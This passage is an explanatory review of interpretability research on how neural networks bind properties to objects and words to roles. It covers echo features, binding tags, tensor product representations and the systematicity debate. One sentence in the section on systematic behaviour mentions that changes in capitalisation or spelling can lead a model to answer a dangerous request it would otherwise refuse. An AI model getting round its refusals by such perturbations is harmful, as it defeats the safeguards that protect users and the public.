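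In October 2026, Peng and colleagues took the opposite approach in their theory of atomic features, stating a strong version precisely enough to test. They postulate that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ features from a fixed list, each with its own direction. They prove that if the features occur in enough different combinations, no other list can describe all the activations using fewer features per input. Any shorter list would need at least twice as many features for some inputs.

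The theory also predicts that autoencoders trained on different collections of text share features. Between 26% and 59% of the features matched, compared with at most 15% for a standard statistical method. Broad features that split into narrower ones should also reappear in large enough autoencoders. Peng and colleagues found cases of this in hierarchies of places, species and word beginnings. These results are evidence against the view that latents only become narrower as autoencoders grow. However, a network could have many stable features and still represent some concepts as curves.

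The days of the week are a difficult case for the theory, which requires any $2K$ directions on the list to be linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. At most two directions in a plane can be independent, so the seven days can't be seven atomic features if they differ only in their positions on a circle. They could be if their vectors also differ outside the plane. Researchers could check whether they do, and whether larger autoencoders keep the same latents for the days or divide the circle differently at each size.

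## How a network keeps a red square apart from a blue triangle

A picture of a red square and a blue triangle contains the same colours and shapes as a picture of a blue square and a red triangle. To tell the two pictures apart, a network has to record which colour belongs to which shape. This is called the binding problem. Here, "red" and "square" are concepts in the interpretability sense.

Adding directions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose

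$$\text{red} = (1,0,0,0), \quad \text{blue} = (0,1,0,0), \quad \text{square} = (0,0,1,0), \quad \text{triangle} = (0,0,0,1).$$

A red square is then (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue triangle is (0, 1, 0, 1), which add up to (1, 1, 1, 1). A blue square is (0, 1, 1, 0) and a red triangle is (1, 0, 0, 1), which also add up to (1, 1, 1, 1). The two sums would be equal for any choice of directions, because both contain the same four vectors. Adding vectors works well enough for one object, but with two it can lose track of which color goes with which shape.

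### Binding with matrices

One solution that Wattenberg and Viégas review in their 2024 survey is to multiply each object's vector by a different matrix before adding:

$$r = Ax + By.$$

Each matrix marks a slot, here one for the first object and one for the second. To see how this works, give every vector above four extra zeros at the end. Let $A$ leave a vector unchanged and let $B$ swap its two halves. The two pictures now have different vectors:

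| First object | Second object | $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| red square | blue triangle | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1) |
| blue square | red triangle | (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1) |

A later layer can check whether the first object is red by taking the inner product of $r$ with $A\,\text{red}$, which is 1 for the first picture and 0 for the second. The inner product of $r$ with $B\,\text{red}$ shows whether the second object is red, and it is 0 for the first picture and 1 for the second.

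The slots don't need separate entries. If $A$ and $B$ are random rotations of a space with many dimensions, the vectors $A\,\text{red}$ and $B\,\text{red}$ will be nearly orthogonal. In a small space they interfere. Suppose red is (1, 0), blue is (0, 1), $A$ leaves vectors unchanged and $B$ turns them 45 degrees counterclockwise. A red object followed by a blue one then gives (0.29, 0.71). Reading out the first slot gives 0.29 for red and 0.71 for blue, so the red object is mistaken for a blue one. Longer lists need more slots and cause more interference.

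Wattenberg and Viégas think transformers could easily work this way. When an attention layer copies information from one token to another, it multiplies the copied vector by a matrix and adds the result to the receiving token's vector.

### Echo features and the gap between prediction and control

If networks use matrices to bind properties to objects, a search for directions will find a separate direction for the same property in each slot. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features.

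Echoes could also explain why the best direction for predicting a behaviour is often not the best one for changing it. In a hypothetical example from the survey, a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous token's vector to each token:

$$t'_i = t_i + A\,t_{i-1}.$$

Let $v$ be the direction for toxic content. A toxic word then shows up along $v$ at its own token and along $Av$ at the next one. If researchers train a probe on the last token of each prompt, and that token is usually a harmless function word, the probe will learn $Av$. It may predict toxic text very well. But subtracting $Av$ leaves $v$ in place, and if the model relies mostly on $v$ to choose the next word, its output will hardly change. Subtracting a probe's direction can also have little effect when the probe has picked up correlations the model doesn't use.

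In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found something similar in the language model Qwen3-32B. Their prompts described eight characters in turn, each with one of 15 traits. While the model read about one character, its activations also contained the previous character's trait, along different directions from the current character's. The probe weights for the current and previous characters' traits had a correlation of only 0.11.

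These look like echo features, but a simple rotation doesn't account for them. A rotation preserves the similarities between vectors, so if "brave" is close to "honest" in one slot, it should be equally close in the other. The two patterns of similarity had a correlation of only 0.34. (Noise in the probe weights may account for some of the difference.)

Bogdan and Lindsey then tested what the model does with the copy. They used lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." and replaced activations with ones from a list where Alice had a different trait. Replacing them at Alice's tokens changed whether the model reported that someone was tall, but replacing them at Bob's tokens had almost no effect on that report, even though Alice's trait can be decoded there. The copy influenced other answers, such as who came after Alice and whether two neighbouring characters had opposite traits. Steering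 with the "tall" found at Bob's tokens could therefore succeed or fail depending on the question.

### Tags for people and countries

A network can also bind things without putting them in the same vector. A transformer could attach matching tags to two tokens, much as a database links two records by giving them the same identifier.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found such tags in the language model LLaMA-30B. A typical prompt stated that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. According to their hypothesis, the activations for the first pair are

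$$f_E(\text{Alice}) + b_E(1) \quad \text{and} \quad f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(1),$$

where $f$ stands for the person or country and $b$ is a binding vector that marks the first pair. Bob and Thailand get the binding vectors for the second pair. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country with the matching tag.

This predicts that researchers can change the contents of a pair without changing its tag. If they replace the activation at "France" with the activation of the first country in another prompt, say Peru, the model should place Alice in Lima. The results matched this prediction. Feng and Steinhardt also altered the model's position information so that Alice and Bob appeared to have swapped places. This made almost no difference, so the binding doesn't depend on the tokens' exact positions.

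The most direct test was to swap the tags. Feng and Steinhardt couldn't measure a tag by itself, but they could estimate the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 samples, so that the particular countries cancelled out. Adding this difference to the first country and subtracting it from the second swaps their tags. The last column shows how often the model still gave the answer that fitted the original text:

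| Tags swapped on | Alice, Bob | France, Thailand | Original answer for first and second person (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 99, 100 |
| the countries | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 3 |
| the people | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
| both | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 97, 99 |

Swapping one set of tags made the model exchange the two answers, and swapping both sets restored the original answers. Random vectors of the same length had no effect. This is unusually good causal evidence, because merely damaging the activations wouldn't produce the other person's city so reliably, and damaging them further wouldn't bring back the original answers.

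The tags are also largely independent of what they bind. In a task with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones estimated from the same task, and the model was 88% accurate. With tags from a task about coloured shapes, it was 71% accurate. Chance was 33%. New tags made by adding multiples of the old ones also worked, but the model confused the pairs when two tags were too close together.

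In a multiple-choice task, however, a related model seemed to store each label with its answer at the answer's tokens, without a separate tag.

Binding vectors pose a problem for methods that look for meaningful directions. The tag for the first pair doesn't represent any property of Alice or France. It matters only because it matches one tag and differs from another. Wattenberg and Viégas warn that autoencoders and ordinary probes may therefore miss this information, which they call "dark matter". A complete list of the latents active for Alice, Bob, France and Thailand could still leave out who lives where.

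### Longer lists

With two pairs, a tag may mean little more than "first" or "second". Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, examined what happens in longer lists, using nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They designed pairs of prompts such as these:

- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

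They copied the activation at the last token of the second prompt into the first. The model's new answer depends on what that activation contains:

| Contents of the copied activation | New answer |
|---|---|
| the position of the pair (second) | jam |
| the name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| a pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |

In lists of 20 pairs or triples, position determined the answer near the beginning and the end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many others came from neighbouring groups. The models compensated by also using the name and the pointer. A formula combining all three matched the probabilities of one model's answers with a similarity of 0.95. Position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every answer as equally likely.

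The pointer isn't simply the answer. When the answer to the second prompt was "cod", a word that didn't occur in the first, copying the activation didn't make the model answer "cod", but making the same copy one layer later did.

People and objects usually have more than one property. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) used texts in which Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. In Llama and Qwen models with 8 billion parameters, the activations for the cities formed a rough grid, with one direction for the person and another for the relation. Shifting an activation along the relation direction made the original answer less likely and the answer from the next column of the grid more likely. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg,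 2026) traced a small group of attention heads that update a binding when the text changes an entity's state.

All of these schemes spread the bindings over several tokens, and many models have trouble when the bindings can't be spread out. Bogdan and Lindsey used the sentences "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Here "food" has to be linked to Alice as the person who prepares it and to Bob as the person who consumes it. Most of the models they tested often got questions about these sentences wrong, although they did almost perfectly when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could handle the shared word, but it isn't known how.

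### Steering from a red square to a blue triangle

Models that process pictures as well as text can use an object's location to keep track of its features. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, showed a Qwen model four coloured shapes and asked for the colour of one of them. The model first located the shape, then retrieved the colour at that location. Swapping the position information of two shapes made the model report the other shape's colour 93% to 99% of the time. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces this position information to both the vision and language parts of the model, and reports that amplifying the information corrected binding errors in natural images.

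In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) asked whether a whole object such as a red square has a usable direction. They combined six colours with six shapes to get 36 objects and looked for a direction for each object in three models. One method was to train a probe to detect the object in pictures with many shapes. Another was to average the activations for pictures showing only that object, in 81 positions, and subtract the overall average.

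To turn object $A$ into object $B$, they replaced the component of every activation $h$ along $A$'s direction with an equal component along $B$'s:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v_A)\,v_A + (h \cdot v_A)\,v_B.$$

To pass the test after it was steered from a red square to a blue triangle, the model had to report a blue triangle, stop reporting a red square, and still report a third object in the picture.

| Source of the directions | Qwen (%) | InternVL (%) | Gemma (%) |
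|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Probes, reduced to their main shared dimensions | 44.2 | 46.8 | 17.9 |
| Averages | 78.1 | 35.9 | 75.3 |

The probes that failed completely at steering had detected the objects in new pictures with 98% to 99.9% accuracy, an extreme case of the gap between prediction and control. A simpler kind of probe detected objects in Qwen only 88% of the time but steered it successfully 53.5% of the time.

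Savietto and colleagues think the probes learned shortcuts that separate the training pictures but that the model doesn't use in its own computation. That is plausible, and it resembles the case of the noisy probes for years of birth. But the probes learned from crowded pictures, while the averages came from pictures of single objects, which may explain part of the difference. The experiment also can't show whether echo features contributed.

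The directions did help predict mistakes. When the models searched a crowded picture for a target such as a purple heart, they made more errors if another object's direction was similar to the target's. They sometimes missed a purple heart or reported one that wasn't there, much as people under pressure sometimes combine the colour of one object with the shape of another. However, the most similar objects were those that shared a colour or shape with the target, and almost any theory of binding errors would predict more errors with those.

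### A sum of parts or a unit for the pair

A network might represent "red square" as the sum of a direction for "red" and a direction for "square", or it might have a separate unit for the combination. Savietto and colleagues favour the sum, because objects that shared a colour or a shape had more similar directions than objects that shared neither.

This rules out a code in which each object has only its own separate unit, but not one that combines shared colour and shape vectors with a component unique to each object. If the colour and shape vectors are orthogonal and equally long, two red objects of different shapes have a cosine of 0.5. If each object also has its own orthogonal component of the same length, the cosine is 0.33. In both cases, two objects with nothing in common have a cosine of 0, so the order of the similarities is the same.

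Subtraction provides a better test. If the vectors are sums, then before researchers rescale them to length 1,

$$v(\text{red square}) = v(\text{red triangle}) + v(\text{blue square}) - v(\text{blue triangle}).$$

Any private components would make the two sides differ. Researchers could estimate the red square's direction from the other three objects, then compare steering with the estimate to steering with the measured direction. If the estimate works equally well, there is no need for a separate unit. If it doesn't, they could check whether the difference between the two directions steers the model by itself.

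The strict test should also use a harder control object. The source, the target and the control never shared a colour or a shape, so the test couldn't detect whether steering also changes other objects that share a feature with the source. Suppose the picture also contains a red circle. If the direction for "red square" is a sum of directions for "red" and "square", the red circle also has a component along it, and the formula for $h'$ replaces half of the circle's red with blue. If the network has a private unit for red squares, steering could leave the circle unchanged. Asking about the red circle after steering would help distinguish a sum from a private unit.

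Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, provide evidence about a vector that has to represent a whole picture. They showed the vision model DINOv2 pictures containing 18 of 64 possible coloured shapes and measured how much information probes could recover about which objects were present, beyond which colours and shapes were present:

| Source of the information | Probe | Binding information recovered (%) |
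|---|---|---|
| One summary vector | linear | 0.8 |
| One summary vector | quadratic | 37.9 |
| One summary vector | large neural network | 42.4 |
| Vectors for all parts of the picture | attention, then quadratic | 94.1 |

A quadratic probe can multiply entries of the vector together. The slots from earlier show why this helps. For the vector $r$ with eight entries, the formula

$$r_1 r_3 + r_5 r_7$$

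is 1 if some slot contains both "red" and "square". It gives 1 for the red square and blue triangle and 0 for the blue square and red triangle, whichever object comes first. A linear probe can't do this if the objects may come in either order. The two possible vectors for the first picture add up to eight ones, and so do the two for the second, so no flat boundary can separate the pictures.

If the summary vector had a direction reserved for red squares, a linear probe should have found it, so the result counts against separate units for pairs, at least in this model. It doesn't support a plain sum of colours and shapes either, because such a sum would contain no information about which colour goes with which shape for a probe to recover. The last row suggests that the model mostly keeps objects apart by representing them in different places, where a simple sum for each object is enough.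 Huang and colleagues measured only what their probes could recover, and the model may not use all of that information.

### Groups inside groups

Binding turns a list of properties into a set of facts by linking each property to the thing that has it, the *a* in Evans's "*a* is F". With tags, a network can represent a red square and a blue triangle, then recombine the same parts to represent a blue square and a red triangle. With a grid like the one Dai and colleagues found, it can also record several relations for each thing.

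Tags and grids don't provide a way to put one fact inside another. "Ann is thinking, and Bob is tall" and "Ann thinks that Bob is tall" could both have one tag for Ann and thinking and another for Bob and tallness. To distinguish them, the network must represent the whole group for Bob and tallness as what Ann thinks, filling a place in the group for Ann and thinking.

Matrix binding could do this if the network applied it repeatedly. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a tree in which each node has the vector $M_1c_1 + M_2c_2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the vectors of the two branches below it. A branch can itself be such a sum. Leaving out a vector for "thinks", Ann's thought about Bob would be

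$$M_1\,\text{Ann} + M_2(M_1\,\text{Bob} + M_2\,\text{tall}) = M_1\,\text{Ann} + M_2M_1\,\text{Bob} + M_2M_2\,\text{tall}.$$

The product of matrices in front of each word records its place in the tree. Each further level would add more echo features, because "tall" would have a different direction at each place it can occur. Wattenberg and Viégas had not found this exact mechanism described before, but they thought transformers could build something like it for shallow trees and suggested looking for it in real networks.

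## Whether networks encode who did what in a sentence

"Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words, so their word vectors have the same sum. To tell the sentences apart, a network has to bind each word to its position in the sentence, much as it has to bind colours to shapes. In the 1980s, philosophers argued about whether neural networks could do this, and their argument still affects how people interpret the evidence from language models.

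### The argument from systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of simple connected units. Both sides agreed that the mind contains representations. In the view Fodor and Pylyshyn called Classical, complex representations have simpler ones as parts, and mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged. In a connectionist network, as they understood it, units only excite or inhibit one another.

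They illustrated the difference with two machines that infer A from "A and B". The Classical machine writes "A&B" on a tape, and this expression contains "A". One rule, to write P whenever something of the form P&Q appears, covers this inference and every similar one. The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A&B" that excites another node labelled "A". Only the label has parts, and the machine would run the same way with different labels. The machine would need another node for each new conjunction.

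Their main argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This is not a coincidence, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. Thinking something requires having a mental representation of it.
4. The only available explanation is that the two representations consist of the same parts in different arrangements, as the two sentences do.
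5. Mental representations therefore have constituents.
6. The nodes of a connectionist network don't have constituents.
7. The mind is therefore not a connectionist network, although such a network might implement a Classical mind.

To support the first premise, they compared knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. A tourist could learn the phrase for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without being able to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but native speakers don't have such gaps. They expected animals not to have them either. An animal that can learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle can presumably also learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

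A connectionist could give the network one feature for John as the lover and another for the girl as the loved one. These features would distinguish the two sentences. But if they have no internal structure, "John as lover" is no more closely related to "John as loved one" than to any other feature, such as "has a handle". A network could then have one without the other, and the first premise would remain unexplained.

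### Smolensky's tensor products

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied that vectors can have constituents. In a tensor product representation, each filler, such as a word, and each role, such as subject or object, has a vector. To bind a filler to a role, we multiply every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector, which gives a matrix. The sum of these matrices represents the whole sentence.

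Suppose the vectors are

$$\text{cats} = (2,1), \quad \text{dogs} = (1,3), \quad \text{subject} = (1,1), \quad \text{object} = (1,2).$$

We can leave out the verb because it has the same role in both sentences. The sentences then have different matrices:

$$\text{cats chase dogs} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 4 & 7 \end{pmatrix},$$

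$$\text{dogs chase cats} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 5 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Recovering a filler from the sum is called unbinding. To recover the subject, we multiply each matrix by a vector whose inner product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role, in this case (2, −1). The first matrix gives (6 − 4, 8 − 7) = (2, 1), which is "cats", and the second gives (6 − 5, 8 − 5) = (1, 3), which is "dogs". Unbinding is exact whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

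Binding a word to a role in this way multiplies the word's vector by a matrix for that role, so tensor products are a form of the matrix binding that Wattenberg and Viégas describe. Each role's matrix works for every word, so a network with a vector for "birds" can use it as a subject or an object without needing a separate feature for each combination.

### Whether the constituents are really there

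Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) rejected this solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*. When a Classical machine writes "A&B", it also writes "A". But the vectors for "cats" and "dogs" don't appear in any row or column of the matrix for "cats chase dogs". Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that such constituents aren't really present when the network represents the sentence, and so can't cause anything.

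They also objected that showing how a network could be systematic doesn't explain why thinkers are systematic as a rule, since a network can use something unsystematic just as well as it can use tensor products. Hadley described this argument as resting on a principle of nomological necessity (what must happen as a matter of law), and thought that if it was right, other connectionist systems would probably fail too.

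The causal objection has a good answer, because a constituent can make a specific difference to what happens next even though it has no place of its own in the matrix. If a later layer multiplies the matrix by (2, −1), replacing "cats" with "birds" in the subject role changes the result, while replacing the object doesn't. The same matrix can be split into countless other sums, but by changing one constituent at a time, researchers can test whether the rest of a network responds to this particular split.

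The objection about laws is harder to answer. Defenders of networks could say that training reliably produces this kind of structure, but in 1991 they had little evidence for that. Even if they are right, they face the dilemma that *Systematicity redux* restates. A network that doesn't explain systematicity is an inadequate theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is not an alternative to the Classical view.

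### Looking for tensor products in trained networks

In August 2026, Smolensky and three colleagues reported that ordinary networks learn something close to tensor products without anyone designing them to. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, used a method called DISCOVER. They start with a guess about which fillers and roles a network represents. They then train a second model to reproduce the network's vectors with the formula

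$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b,$$

where $f_i \otimes r_i$ is the matrix that binds filler $i$ to its role. Training sets only the filler vectors, the role vectors, and the values of $W$ and $b$, which turn the summed matrix into a vector of the right size. Finally, they insert the reproduced vectors into the original network in place of its own and count how often it still gives the correct answer.

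They first tried this on small recurrent networks that reverse lists of up to six letters. Such a network compresses the whole list into one vector of 64 numbers and then writes the list backwards. They compared five role schemes:

| Role scheme | Role of M in the list Q M Z C | Result for reversing networks |
|---|---|---|
| Position from the left | second | poor |
| Position from the right | third from last | nearly as good as both positions |
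| Both positions | second, and third from last | at least 99.98% correct in each of ten networks |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z | worse than both positions |
| Bag of words | present | poor |

The failures show that the formula can't fit just anything. The scheme based on neighbours did worse than the scheme with both positions, even though it has 729 possible roles rather than 21, and so many more adjustable numbers. When McCoy and colleagues trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task where the original order doesn't matter, the bag of words worked reasonably well. They also tested three other kinds of network, including transformers, and two other tasks that depend on order. With both positions as the role, average accuracy was at least 97.3% for every combination of network and task.

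### The full stop at the end of a sentence

McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models, from GPT-2-XL to Gemma-3-27b. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct each sentence from the model's activation vector at the full stop, the earliest point at which the model has processed the whole sentence. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the decoder was always right, in every model and at every layer tested. It was also always right when they instead gave it tensor products built from three roles, for subject, verb and object. The vector at the full stop therefore records who helped whom, in a form that a sum of word-role pairs captures.

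But for more complicated sentences, with relative clauses or passive verbs, roles based on word order fitted these vectors much better than roles based on grammar. This remained true when the decoder had to output the sentence's grammatical structure. The full stop may therefore record that "spy" comes last in "The poet was helped by the spy" without marking the spy as the one who helped.

The decoder often did better with the tensor products than with the vectors it had been trained on. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, its accuracy was 96% with the tensor products and 71% with the model's own vectors. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model's vectors have this structure only approximately, and that the formula removes some of the noise. This explanation is reasonable, but because the results come from a decoder the researchers trained, they don't show that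 the language models themselves use the structure.

### Replacing and editing a model's own vectors

To test whether a language model uses tensor products, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and turning sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question. They replaced the model's vectors with tensor products at all 25 layers, for every input token except standard wording such as the instructions, so GPT-OSS had to produce its answer from the tensor products alone.

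With the best role scheme, the largest average drop in the network's accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Its normal accuracy was 76% on syllogisms and at least 94% on the other tasks. This scheme assumes that the vector at each token contains all the words so far, and that a word's role depends on both its own position in the structure and the current token's position. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector at "poet" contains "spy" in the role of a subject noun relative to an object noun. Schemes in which each vector contained only its own word did worse. Here, unlike at the full stop, roles based on grammar also fitted better than roles based on word order, though only slightly in the language tasks.

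Replacing everything at once doesn't show that the parts have separate effects, so McCoy and colleagues also edited single parts. Suppose the input is "The clever doctor helped the lawyer". To move "clever" to the lawyer, they subtract its binding to the role of subject adjective and add its binding to the role of object adjective:

$$-\,f_{\text{clever}} \otimes r_{\text{subject adjective}} + f_{\text{clever}} \otimes r_{\text{object adjective}}.$$

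GPT-OSS should then respond as if the input had been "The doctor helped the clever lawyer". In the present-tense task, edits that moved an adjective from the object to the subject succeeded 98% of the time, and edits that moved a relative clause succeeded 95.8% of the time. The average success rate over 31 kinds of edit in all six tasks was 90.3%.

These edits change every vector that should contain the word. When the researchers changed only the vectors at the word itself, swapping one word for another still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new role worked much less often. GPT-OSS seems to spread information about a sentence's structure over many tokens.

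The edits might have changed only a word's place in the sequence. To check, McCoy and colleagues used pairs of edits that make the same change in word order but different changes in grammar:

| Before | After | Change in grammar |
|---|---|---|
| The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian | The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian | from a phrase about the subject to the object |
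| The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian | The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian | from the object to a phrase about the object |

In both cases, "popular" moves from fifth to eighth place. If only word order mattered, the edit designed for one sentence should work on the other. Edits succeeded at least 94% of the time on the kind of sentence they were designed for. When the researchers swapped the edits, the success rate was at most 7% for sentences with prepositional phrases like these, but up to 61% for sentences with relative clauses. The edits therefore act mostly on grammatical structure, with some influence from word order in sentences with relative clauses.

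Researchers can subtract one constituent, add another and predict the resulting sentence. This is strong evidence against the claim that such constituents can't cause anything, at least in GPT-OSS.

### Words in roles the method had not seen

The experiments so far don't rule out the kind of feature that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised. If the filler and role vectors have enough dimensions, DISCOVER can learn an unrelated vector for every pair, such as one for "scientist as subject" and another for "scientist as object", and would then fit a network that has no general way of binding words to roles.

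McCoy and colleagues therefore left some pairs out when they trained DISCOVER. For example, "scientist" might appear in the training sentences but never as the subject, and DISCOVER would then have to produce the vector for a sentence where it is the subject. This should be possible only if the network binds "scientist" to its role in the same way as other words. Otherwise, DISCOVER could at best identify the leftover words and place them at random. Three words in unseen roles can be placed in six ways, so it would be right one time in six.

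They checked this reasoning on two artificial encoders, one that used tensor products and one that gave each pair its own random vector. DISCOVER fitted both well on pairs it had seen. On unseen pairs, it succeeded with the tensor products and failed completely with the random vectors.

DISCOVER did far better than guessing on unseen pairs for the language models' full stops, except at the first layer in some cases. It also did well for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic. The full-stop results depended on a penalty that encourages DISCOVER to use few dimensions. In the tests used to set its strength, with five unseen pairs per input, the penalty raised accuracy for three language models from 0% to between 86% and 90%. The result still stands, since no penalty could help DISCOVER predict vectors that had nothing in common. On the three grammatical tasks in GPT-OSS, accuracy with two unseen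 pairs was already 100% without the penalty.

### What a good fit leaves open

DISCOVER relies on the researchers to supply the fillers and roles. They could do this because they generated the inputs from fixed templates or simple grammars, so they knew the structure of each one. Ordinary text is much less regular, and nobody has shown that the same formula fits a model's vectors for a novel or a conversation. GPT-OSS is also the only language model whose own behaviour was tested.

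A formula that fits well may also include information the network doesn't represent. If a network recorded only positions from the left, a formula with positions from both ends would fit it just as well, because the extra positions could be left unused. McCoy and colleagues used the same roles for all 25 layers of GPT-OSS, although different layers probably represent different things. They accepted this because they wanted to know whether the vectors have role-filler structure at all, rather than exactly which roles a network uses.

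These experiments also treated each role as a separate label without parts, so a role such as "adjective in a phrase about the subject" had its own vector, which didn't have to be built from a vector for subjects. Tensor products can represent nested thoughts such as "Ann thinks that Bob is tall" by using one bound structure as the filler of another, but McCoy and colleagues haven't tested whether language models do this.

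The results also don't explain how a network computes these vectors. Transformers don't usually contain a step that calculates tensor products, so they must arrive at the same structure in some other way. Fodor and Pylyshyn required representations to have structure and mental processes to respond to it. The edits show that GPT-OSS's output depends on the structure, but they don't show that a general rule like the one for P&Q produces that output.

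McCoy and colleagues don't think their results show that networks simply implement a Classical architecture, as one side of the dilemma would require. They argue that networks only approximate symbols, since 90.3% is high but not perfect, and that the departures from symbolic structure might help networks handle the less regular parts of language. They acknowledge that the departures might also be noise. If so, a Classicist could reasonably cite the result as support.

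### Systematic behaviour and systematic representations

Recent language models behave much more systematically than Fodor and Pylyshyn would have expected of a network. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) points out that these models' abilities are related to one another, unlike those of someone with a phrase book. The models can combine ideas that are unlikely to have occurred together in training, for example by writing a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. Even in GPT-2's output, about 67% of sentences had a grammatical structure that no training sentence shared. The models are still not fully systematic, since changes in capitalisation or spelling can lead a model to answer a dangerous request that it would otherwise refuse.

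Griffiths and colleagues conclude that systematic behaviour is no longer good evidence that human minds use symbols, because networks now behave systematically too. DISCOVER complicates this conclusion. If networks are systematic because they have learned something close to symbols, Fodor and Pylyshyn may have been right that systematicity requires symbols but underestimated what networks can learn.

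Behavioural tests can't distinguish between these possibilities, as Vegner and colleagues emphasise. They separate behavioural systematicity, which is success on new combinations, from representational systematicity, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn argued for. Most benchmarks test only behaviour. In one well-known benchmark, networks must turn commands such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice" into sequences of actions, but a network can do well with simple tricks that don't need structured representations.

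What a network's success shows also depends on how new the word combinations are. Vegner and colleagues use a scale that Hadley proposed in 1994. A weakly systematic learner can handle new sentences if every word appears in a position it held during training. A strongly systematic learner can also handle words in positions where it has never encountered them. A large language model has probably seen most common words in every ordinary position, so its success with everyday sentences is evidence only of weak systematicity.

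Researchers test stronger forms by training smaller networks on restricted data. In one study, networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. Later results were better. Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers put known words into familiar structures almost perfectly, but almost always fail when they need new structures, such as more deeply nested phrases. Removing accidental patterns from the training data improved their performance considerably, so some of these failures came from the tests.

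The DISCOVER results don't show how systematic language models are in Hadley's sense. McCoy and colleagues withheld word-role pairs only from DISCOVER, and the language models had probably been trained on many sentences with "scientist" as the subject. The researchers suggest that a network might develop compositional representations only for combinations it has encountered. Its vectors could then be orderly even if it failed on new combinations.

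### The generality constraint

GPT-OSS meets a limited version of Evans's generality constraint, which requires that thinkers can recombine the parts of their thoughts. Within the templates, researchers can move "clever" from one noun to another, and the model uses the result correctly. The binding is also regular enough to predict for pairs outside DISCOVER's training data.

However, the constraint is about thoughts, and turning a sentence into the passive doesn't require thinking that anyone is clever. A program with only the rules of English grammar could do it with made-up words. The syllogisms are better evidence, because the model has to draw a conclusion from the premises, but they too have a fixed form that a program could follow without using the meanings of the words. Researchers could make the test more demanding by editing the structure so that "clever" describes the lawyer instead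 of the doctor, and asking which of them is more likely to solve a difficult puzzle. To answer correctly, the model would have to combine the edited structure with what it has learned about cleverness.

Clapp and Duhau describe stricter readings on which a thinker must be capable of all the recombinations, including those it has never encountered. To test whether a language model meets this requirement, researchers could train it on text in which certain names never occur as subjects, then construct the vectors for those names as subjects from the model's other bindings. If the model could use these vectors but couldn't produce them from an ordinary sentence, its representations would allow more combinations than it could form by itself.
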